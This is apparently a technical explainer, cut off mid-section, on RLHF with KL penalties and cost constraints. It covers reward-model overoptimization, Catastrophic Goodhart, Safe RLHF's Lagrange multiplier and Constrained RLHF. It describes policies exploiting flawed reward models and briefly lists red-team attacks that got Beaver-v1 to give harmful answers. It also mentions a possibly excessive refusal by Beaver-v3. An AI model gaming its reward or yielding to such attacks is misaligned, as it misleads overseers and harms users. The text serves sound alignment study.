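# Fine-tuning language models with a KL penalty and constraints on outcomes

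## Background: the KL penalty, cost constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgments of its responses. Developers train a second network to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that this network scores highly. The scores are only an estimate of what people want, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

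A KL penalty limits how much a model changes. Since 2023, researchers have also added outcome constraints, which apply to the scores of the model's responses. A constraint might require the average harmfulness of the responses to stay under a limit. Many training objectives now contain both a KL penalty and an outcome constraint.

### RLHF in three steps

Later papers treat as conventional the pipeline that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that picks actions; here it means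 a language model's probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.)

Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. The reward model r maps a prompt and a response to a single number, and its training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

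where σ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores is then an estimate of the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

When a user asks for something dangerous, the helpful response differs from the harmless one. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on labels that prioritize helpfulness can easily score a harmful answer above a refusal.

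In the last step the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

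The KL divergence, measured in nats, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses the same β·KL penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual implementation gives the reward once, at the end of the response, but applies the penalty at each token (a word or word fragment), based on the difference in log-probability between the two policies.

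### The exact optimum and what β does

For a fixed prompt the best policy has a closed form. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model outputs, contains a compact derivation: add a term that forces the probabilities to sum to one, set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero, and solve. The result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

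with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave for any β above zero, so there is only one such policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

β is the exchange rate between reward and departure from the reference policy. Training multiplies the odds between any two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is their reward difference, so a response that scores β points above another gains a factor of e, about 2.7, in relative probability. With a large β, the policy hardly moves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that as β falls towards zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response among those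 the reference policy can produce. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability for any β. With no penalty, the optimal model always repeats its single best-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt on a dangerous subject has only four possible replies. Each reply has a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, and a positive cost means the reply is harmful.

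| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Probability after training on reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0 | −2 | 0.07 |
| Safe help | 0.30 | 2 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Harmful help | 0.19 | 3 | +3 | 0.54 |
| Catastrophic help | 0.01 | 4 | +10 | 0.08 |

The mean cost of the reference policy is 0.50·(−2) + 0.30·(−1) + 0.19·3 + 0.01·10 = −0.63, and its harmful share (the fraction of replies with a cost above zero) is 20%. Training on reward alone with β = 1 multiplies each reference probability by e raised to the reward, which gives weights of 0.50, 2.22, 3.82 and 0.55. Dividing these by their sum, about 7.08, gives the last column. The mean cost rises to about +1.93, the harmful share to about 62%, and the probability of the catastrophic reply from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 13.

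Raising β is a poor remedy. At β = 4 the mean cost falls back to just under zero, but 30% of replies are still harmful, and the gain in mean reward over the reference policy shrinks from 1.34 to 0.41. No value of β brings the harmful share below 20%, because both harmful replies have higher rewards than both harmless ones, so any shift in probability towards higher-reward replies increases that share.

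### Overoptimization

The reward in this example measures helpfulness correctly, which real reward models do not. People had known for years that optimizing too hard against a learned score eventually makes responses worse, but they didn't know how fast. Measuring this with human judges would have taken far too many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, which they treated as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold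 scores.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it for a while, flattened and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization, and they found that simple curves describe it. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

and for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed d(a − bd). The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a smaller b means that the policy can travel further before quality turns down. Larger proxies had smaller b. More comparison data helped too, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance at any size. The best-of-n curve passed a real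 test: the team wrote it down after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

The paper offers an explanation for why the gold score falls. Suppose longer answers are nearly always better in the proxy's training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy learns to write longer answers. Past some point, the answers get longer without getting better. By then, optimization has moved the policy to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data.

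In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not fix this. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they ran nearly all their other experiments with the penalty at zero. Their gold score also comes from a network, so the experiment leaves out any gap between labels and what people really want.

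*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curve beyond GPT-3, fitting the same reinforcement-learning form to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the form fits with half the error of a quadratic. Gao and colleagues could not cleanly describe the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a law in which the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. They derive it for responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, which is a drastic simplification. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies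 of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law accounts for 97 to 99% of the variance. If the law is right, the useful KL budget is small and grows slowly, since doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

### What the KL penalty leaves open

KL divergence depends only on probabilities, not on reward or cost. Two policies can therefore have the same KL divergence from the reference policy even if one is much more dangerous.

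The four replies give an exact example. Removing both harmful replies from the reference policy and rescaling the rest gives refusal a probability of 0.625 and safe help 0.375. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then log 1.25, or about 0.22 nats. Raising the harmful share of the reference policy from 20% to 50%, while keeping the proportions within the harmless pair and within the harmful pair, gives the same KL divergence. The two policies therefore receive the same penalty, but the half-harmful policy has the higher objective because its mean reward is 1.9, compared with 0.75 for the harmless policy.

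Gao and colleagues noted that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting any score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed an extreme case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high scores are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can shift a probability of about c/t onto responses that score above t. Its mean reward rises by about c, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The mean proxy reward can therefore be made arbitrarily large with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no gain in real quality.

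The same paper offers mostly reassuring evidence about whether actual reward models behave this way. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found distributions that looked light-tailed, though one plot was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would diverge from its base model by more than 13 nats and gain only a few hundredths of a point of reward. They prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no ceiling, relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving true quality. Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions, since they concede that it seems to fail in practice, and the falling gold scores of 2022 suggest the same.

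*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL limit shrinks the region in which a policy can exploit a bad score without changing the score itself. The paper also cites large training runs from 2025 that dropped the KL term on reasoning tasks where developers wanted the model to change a lot. A developer who wants fewer harmful responses has to include harm explicitly in the optimization problem.

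### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The direct way is to give harm a score of its own, c(x,y), and a limit τ:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\le\tau .$$

This is an expected-cost constraint. Research on safe reinforcement learning had long used constraints of this form, and Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought them to language models with a learned cost model and an adaptive multiplier. The multiplier comes from the Lagrangian, a function that folds the constraint into the objective:

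$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-\tau\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of reward points subtracted for each point of cost. The aim is to maximize L over policies and minimize it over λ ≥ 0. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If its cost is below the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where the extra term vanishes. For any fixed λ, the problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward instead of r.

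β has the same standing, as a price on distance. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, replace the KL penalty with a hard limit on the divergence and show that the unique solution is again the reference policy tilted by an exponential of the reward, with the strength of the tilt set so that the divergence exactly reaches the limit. A developer who fixes β chooses the price of distance and accepts whatever distance results. With a cost constraint it is the limit that stays fixed, and training has to find the price.

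The usual search alternates between two updates. The policy takes some training steps on r − λc with the KL penalty in place. Then the trainer estimates the mean cost of fresh responses and sets

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-\tau)\big)$$

with a small step size η, so that the price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. In the four-reply case with a limit of zero, start from λ = 0 and the policy that training on reward produced. Its mean cost is +1.93, and a step size of 0.1 lifts λ to about 0.19. The combined score of catastrophic help drops from 4 to about 2.1, already below safe help at 2.2, while harmful help still leads at 2.4. Let the policy settle at its new optimum and the mean cost is about +0.54. It is still over the limit, so λ rises again.

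The objective is concave in the policy's probabilities and the mean cost is linear in them, so the constrained optimum and the solution of the max–min problem coincide as long as some policy stays strictly under the limit (here the reference policy does, at −0.63). This guarantee does not carry over to optimizing a neural network's weights. In practice, the multiplier accumulates past violations, so it is often too high by the time the policy complies, and the mean cost oscillates around the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced constraint violations during training to this overshoot and damped it by letting λ also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely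 recognized difficulty, even with a single multiplier.

At the optimum the multiplier and the constraint satisfy a condition known as complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c]-\tau\big)=0 .$$

Either λ* is zero or the optimal policy's mean cost equals the limit. With a limit of +2 in the example, the policy trained on reward has a mean cost of +1.93, so λ* is zero and the constraint changes nothing. With a limit of zero, λ* is positive and the optimal policy has a mean cost of zero, although the reference policy started at −0.63. So when the constraint binds, the optimal policy is as harmful on average as the limit allows.

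### Quantiles, tails and dominance

Developers can also constrain features of the cost distribution other than its mean. A quantile is the cost level that a given fraction of responses does not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of a given fraction of the responses, the worst ones, for example the worst 5%. First-order stochastic dominance here means that, for every cost level, the trained policy exceeds it no more often than the reference policy does. Researchers turned this condition into a training constraint in 2026.

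A policy can get worse on one of these measures and not on another. In the four-reply example, the 90% quantile is +3 both before and after training on reward with β = 1, so a limit on that quantile would not distinguish the two policies. The CVaR of the worst 10% rises from 3.7 to about 8.4, because the catastrophic reply now makes up most of that tail. Dominance fails by a wide margin. The trained policy's cost exceeds −2 in 93% of replies, compared with 50% for the reference policy; it exceeds −1 in 62%, compared with 20%, and +3 in about 8%, compared with 1%.

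## Safe RLHF, 2023: a learned cost model and an adaptive multiplier

The table in the four-reply example listed the costs, but for real responses someone has to estimate them. The estimates need a meaningful zero point, because a limit on harm is useful only if we know which scores count as harmful. Dai and colleagues at Peking University trained a network on human labels to produce such a score, then used it to constrain the fine-tuning of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that could give both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. They called the method Safe RLHF and the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

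### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators say which of two responses is better overall. If the prompt asks for advice on becoming a serial killer, they have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness to choose between a detailed answer and a refusal, and people weigh these differently. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two qualities separately. The annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The detailed answer to the serial-killer prompt ranks above the refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

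The labelling scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset paper by some of the same researchers. *BeaverTails* also reports an early trial of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on Alpaca-7B, which shifted the distribution of costs downwards on adversarial prompts.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels, and approved at least 90% of them when the questions were separate but less than 80% when annotators gave a single preference.

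Dai and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary PPO on single-preference labels for the same first-round responses. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. The two models differed in both labels and training method, so this comparison can't show how much the separate labels contributed.

### The cost model

The reward model uses the pairwise loss from ordinary RLHF, applied to the helpfulness rankings. The cost model c has the same architecture, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA network with its last layer replaced by a single output, but its loss has an extra term. Here y_w is the more harmful response of a pair, y_l the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. Training minimizes

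$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The pairwise term trains the cost model to give the worse of two responses a higher cost. Like the reward-model loss, it leaves the zero point arbitrary, so the safety-label term is needed to set it. Suppose the cost model gives a dangerous answer 5 and a refusal 3. The pairwise term is only about 0.13 because the order is right, but the label term adds about 3.06 because the refusal is safe and has a positive cost. Lowering both scores by 4, to 1 and −1, leaves the pairwise term at 0.13 and cuts the label term to about 0.63. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

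Dai and colleagues explain the label term with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The label then adds a comparison with this response, which is less harmful than any unsafe response and more harmful than any safe one. Since σ(c) is the modelled probability that a response with cost c is more harmful than the imaginary one, we can read c roughly as the log-odds that an annotator would call the response unsafe. A cost of +3 corresponds to a probability of about 95%, and −3 to about 5%.

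One of two ablations of this loss removes the label term. Without it, the cost model ranked 69.5% of the first-round test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than chance because about half the responses were unsafe. Adding the term, which puts the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at a cost of zero, raised ranking accuracy to 74.47% and label accuracy to 95.62%.

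In the other ablation, Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and the trained policy was much less harmless than under Safe RLHF. In about 85% of the first-round pairs, both responses had the same safety label, so only the rankings showed which was worse. The classifier may therefore have given too little guidance to a policy that gives mostly unsafe answers at first and needs to learn that some are less bad than others.

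### From every response to the average

With zero fixed as the boundary, the natural requirement is that c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the policy might produce. Dai and colleagues start from this requirement and then drop it, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to enforce it. Training sees only a sample of responses, while a language model gives some probability to an enormous number of others. They settle for a condition on the average:

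$$J_C=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(x,y)]+d\;\le\;0 .$$

This is an expected-cost constraint with the limit τ = −d. The constant d adds a safety margin, which Dai and colleagues describe in their conference slides as a way "to overshoot the constraint". With d = 3, responses must average −3 or lower, well inside the safe region. The margin helps, but it doesn't restore the original requirement, because nine responses at −5 and one at +15 also average −3.

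### The multiplier update

The policy and the multiplier take turns, as in the Lagrangian method generally, but Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ:

$$\ln\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C .$$

The step size is α. The extra factor λ appears because the rule updates ln λ, and the derivative of λJ_C with respect to ln λ is λJ_C. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive, so no cut-off at zero is necessary. The estimate of J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores.

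The logarithm also changes how fast λ moves. With α = 0.01, the value in the first round, and a mean cost 2 points over the limit, one update adds about 0.02 to λ if λ is 1, about 0.53 if it is 5, and only 0.0002 if it is 0.1. The usual rule would add 0.02 in every case. So if λ has fallen while the mean cost was below the limit, it rises slowly when the cost exceeds the limit again.

If the policy cannot meet the cost limit, λ grows faster and faster. When the cost exceeds the limit by a constant amount, 1/λ falls at a nearly constant rate, and λ becomes extremely large as 1/λ nears zero. Starting from λ = 1 with an excess of 2 points, this would happen after roughly 50 updates.

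### The KL penalty inside the constraint

The main text of the Safe RLHF paper states the problem with a reward and a cost but no KL term. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) both add one, restating Safe RLHF as maximizing reward minus a fixed β times the KL divergence, subject to a limit on mean cost.

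The training procedure in the paper's appendix is different. In the 2023 preprint, Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty in half and put one half into the reward and the other into the cost:

$$\hat r=r-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad \hat c=c+\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

(Here r, c and the log-ratio all refer to the whole response.) The policy then maximizes r̂ − λĉ, divided by 1+λ.

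The division comes from earlier safe reinforcement learning. Stooke and colleagues used it because a large λ otherwise causes very large parameter updates that destabilize training. Dividing a whole objective by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Earlier methods also had no penalty for distance from a fixed model. In the standard recipe in *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, the policy has to stay close only to its previous iterate.

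Safe RLHF does have a reference policy, and λ multiplies the half of the KL penalty that sits in the cost. Taking expectations gives

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{KL}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]-\lambda\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{KL}\Big)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

This has the form of ordinary RLHF, with a combined score of (r − λc)/(1+λ) and a KL coefficient of β/2. The closed form for ordinary RLHF therefore gives the optimum:

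$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\big(r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)\big)}{\beta\,(1+\lambda)}\right).$$

The formula describes an idealized optimum. It leaves out PPO's clipping of large policy changes and an additional loss that encourages the model to reproduce its supervised training data.

As λ rises, the weight on reward shrinks, but the KL term keeps its weight. The penalty for one nat of divergence is therefore equivalent to β(1+λ)/2 points of reward, which is β/2 at λ = 0, β at λ = 1, and 3β at λ = 5. A developer who chooses β = 0.1 doesn't know how strong the penalty for moving away from the reference policy will end up being relative to reward, because that depends on the final value of λ.

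The weight on cost is limited too, however large λ gets. As λ grows without bound, λ/(1+λ) approaches 1 and the reward drops out, so the tilt approaches exp(−2c/β). In the four-reply example with β = 2, the optimum changes with λ as follows.

| λ | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful share | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 62% | +1.93 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 6.6% | −1.21 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.9% | −1.67 |
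| Unlimited | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.2% | −1.81 |

In the split version, no value of λ brings the mean cost below about −1.81, although a policy that always refused would score −2. With a separate KL term at a fixed coefficient of 2, λ = 4 would give −1.82, and higher values would approach −2. If a developer set a limit of −1.9 in the split version, λ would rise indefinitely while the mean cost stayed near −1.81. The policy would look stable, and only the rising λ would show that the limit could not be met.

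Safe RLHF updates the multiplier λ using the cost model's raw scores, but its policy loss uses the cost with half the KL penalty added. The two updates therefore correspond to slightly different optimization problems. If they settle with λ above zero, the mean cost equals the limit, and the policy maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β(1+λ)/2, among policies that meet the limit.

In the version of the paper published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Dai and colleagues changed the formula to put the full β into both the reward and the cost. This removes the factor of 2 from the exponent and raises the lowest mean cost in the example to about −1.63. Both versions list β = 0.1 and the same main results, so at most one of the formulas can describe the actual runs.

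For those runs, the floor was a mild limit under either formula. At β = 0.1, the preprint's formula lets a one-point difference in cost change the odds between two responses by a factor of e²⁰, almost 500 million. With the published formula, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. In the four-reply example, both formulas put the floor very close to −2. A developer who raised β to hold the model closer to its reference policy would also raise the floor.

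*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text. It keeps the logarithmic update, the KL term in both reward and cost, and the division by 1+λ.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times. In each round, the latest model gave three to six responses to each prompt in a new mix. Annotators labelled the responses, and the team trained new reward and cost models on the labels, then updated the policy using PPO with the multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to the mix.

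| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on mean cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from attacks on the model | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled response pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Unsafe responses in those pairs | 51% | 30% | 11% |
| Cost model, ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safe/unsafe accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

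Some of the successful attacks were simple. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused and then discussed the options. It also played a bigot when told to and completed a harmful sentence when given the opening words. Beaver-v3 refused all of these requests. It also refused to list the advantages of restricting access to education, although Beaver-v2 had listed them. Dai and colleagues count Beaver-v2's answer as a successful attack, though others might call Beaver-v3's refusal excessive.

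The team built its own evaluation set from three sources: prompts written for the 14 harm categories, open-source prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. On this set, human annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

Helpfulness also improved. Human judges and GPT-4 compared the models' responses in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players.

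| Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and 238 points means about 80%. Human judges and GPT-4 both found gains, but the helpfulness gain was about 1.5 times as large in the human ratings as in GPT-4's.

These results are strong, but I have some reservations about the measurement. The project's own annotators labelled the evaluation responses, so the fall to 2.45% shows that the model learned this group's idea of harm. Some test prompts also came from the same attack campaigns that supplied training prompts. However, the figure comes from people reading the responses, not from the cost model that training had optimized against.

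The cost model's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it detected the few unsafe responses that remained by the third round, which matter most at that stage. Only about 11% of the responses in the labelled pairs were unsafe by then. If the test data had a similar mix, a model that labelled every response safe would have been right about 89% of the time, more often than the cost model was.

For quick evaluation, Dai and colleagues also trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on balanced data from all three rounds. The unified cost model ranked 70.44% of test pairs correctly and matched 85.83% of the safety labels. Researchers still use the released models as judges. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) scores responses with the unified pair and uses GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4 for direct comparisons. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) uses the Beaver-7B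 models as its main automated judge, partly because they are open and, unlike a commercial model, cannot change without notice. But a judge that ranks only about 70% of pairs correctly provides limited evidence of small differences between methods.

### How much the multiplier contributed

The whole procedure, not the multiplier alone, reduced harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%. To isolate the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues compared it with fixed weights. They trained policies on the score r − νc, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF.

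In theory, an adaptive multiplier has no advantage over a fixed weight set to the final λ, because both reach the same optimum if the KL penalty is handled the same way. The adaptive multiplier spares the developer from having to guess that λ in advance. If Safe RLHF still beat every fixed weight, the reason must be the details of the comparison or the path that training took.

The grid is coarse, so the best weight may lie between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5. Training also stops well short of the optimum, so it matters that λ can be high while the model is harmful and fall once the model meets the constraint. The training curve for the first round, about 300 steps long, shows this pattern.

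The KL penalty may also confound the comparison with fixed weights. The formula for the fixed-weight score has no division by 1+ν. If those runs kept β at 0.1, a weight of 100 would have multiplied the cost by 1,000 in the exponent of the ideal solution, whereas Safe RLHF at λ = 100 would multiply it by about 20. The runs with large weights would then have had hardly any effective KL penalty, which would partly explain their poor results.

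To avoid overoptimization, Dai and colleagues used a small human evaluation and the unified models to choose the training checkpoint for every method. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that neither the KL penalty nor the multiplier had to prevent overoptimization alone.

The multiplier's effect across the three rounds is harder to isolate because several other things changed too. The limit dropped from 0 to −3 in the second round. The attacks added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data had missed, and Dai and colleagues credit them with helping to make the later models more harmless. Each round also used new reward and cost models trained on responses from the current policy, which should reduce the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues described. Dai and colleagues don't report a three-round run with a fixed weight, which would separate the multiplier's effect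 from those of the other changes.

Among the labelled responses, the unsafe share fell from 51% in round 1 to 30% in round 2 and 11% in round 3. Alpaca-7B produced the responses for round 1, Beaver-v1 those for round 2 and Beaver-v2 those for round 3. The first round of training used no attack prompts and a limit of zero. The unsafe share dropped substantially after it, but much harm remained for the later rounds to remove. Because the prompts also changed each round, these figures give only a rough picture of how much the models improved.

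The multiplier probably helped most by making it practical to repeat fine-tuning over several rounds. New reward and cost models can have different scales, so a fixed weight that suited one round may be wrong for the next. A limit on cost carries over better because the safety labels set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses in every round. The team still set the limit, the starting λ and its step size by hand, and changed all three between the first and second rounds.

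In each round, annotation took about two weeks and quality control another week, while training took 10 to 20 hours. The labels cost about $70,000 in total and the training equipment about $120,000.

### Resetting the reference policy

Dai and colleagues computed the KL penalty relative to Alpaca-7B in the first round, Beaver-v1 in the second, and Beaver-v2 in the third. Each round therefore began with a KL divergence of zero, and the penalty limited how far the model moved in that round. No KL term limited the total distance from Alpaca-7B.

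In the idealized solution, the exponents of successive rounds add up:

$$\pi_3(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{2\,\big(r_k(x,y)-\lambda_k\,c_k(x,y)\big)}{\beta\,(1+\lambda_k)}\right),$$

where π₀ is Alpaca-7B and r_k, c_k and λ_k are the reward, cost and final multiplier of round k. If these stayed the same throughout, three rounds with coefficient β would have the same effect as one round with β/3.

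Resetting also lowers the cost floor. In the four-reply example with β = 2 and an unlimited λ, the mean cost is −1.81 after one round, −1.92 after two and −1.97 after three. The penalty measures divergences of about 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02 nats in those rounds, a total of 0.37, but the final policy's divergence from the original is 0.58 nats. KL divergences aren't additive across rounds, so a developer who sums them can underestimate how far the model has moved from the original.

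This freedom makes sense for a starting model like Alpaca-7B. About half of its responses on the evaluation set were harmful, and a permanent penalty for moving away from it would have hindered the change that Dai and colleagues wanted. But the reset also removes protection against slow drift. A flaw that the reward model scores highly can grow a little in every round, and the penalty never measures the total growth.

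In all three rounds, the loss also included a reward for assigning high probability to the responses in the same Alpaca training data. The coefficient on this term fell from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third, so this tie to the starting model also weakened.

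## Constrained RLHF, 2023: reward targets to stop overoptimization

Safe RLHF limits the average cost but not the reward. Training keeps raising the helpfulness score as far as the cost limit and the KL penalty allow, and Dai and colleagues relied on evaluating training checkpoints to catch overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) limited the reward instead. They estimated each reward model's proxy point, the value beyond which increases lower true quality, and trained the policy to reach that value without exceeding it.

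Constrained RLHF is meant for systems that add up several reward models, each scoring a different aspect of a response. Overoptimization is harder to manage in these systems because one reward may pass its proxy point while another is still well short of its own, so no single stopping time suits every reward. The developer also has to choose the weights in the sum, and the best weights for a short run may be wrong for a long one.

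### Closeness as the objective

Ordinary RLHF maximizes reward and charges for distance from the reference policy. Moskovitz and colleagues swap the two. In their preferred version, closeness is the objective and the rewards become constraints:

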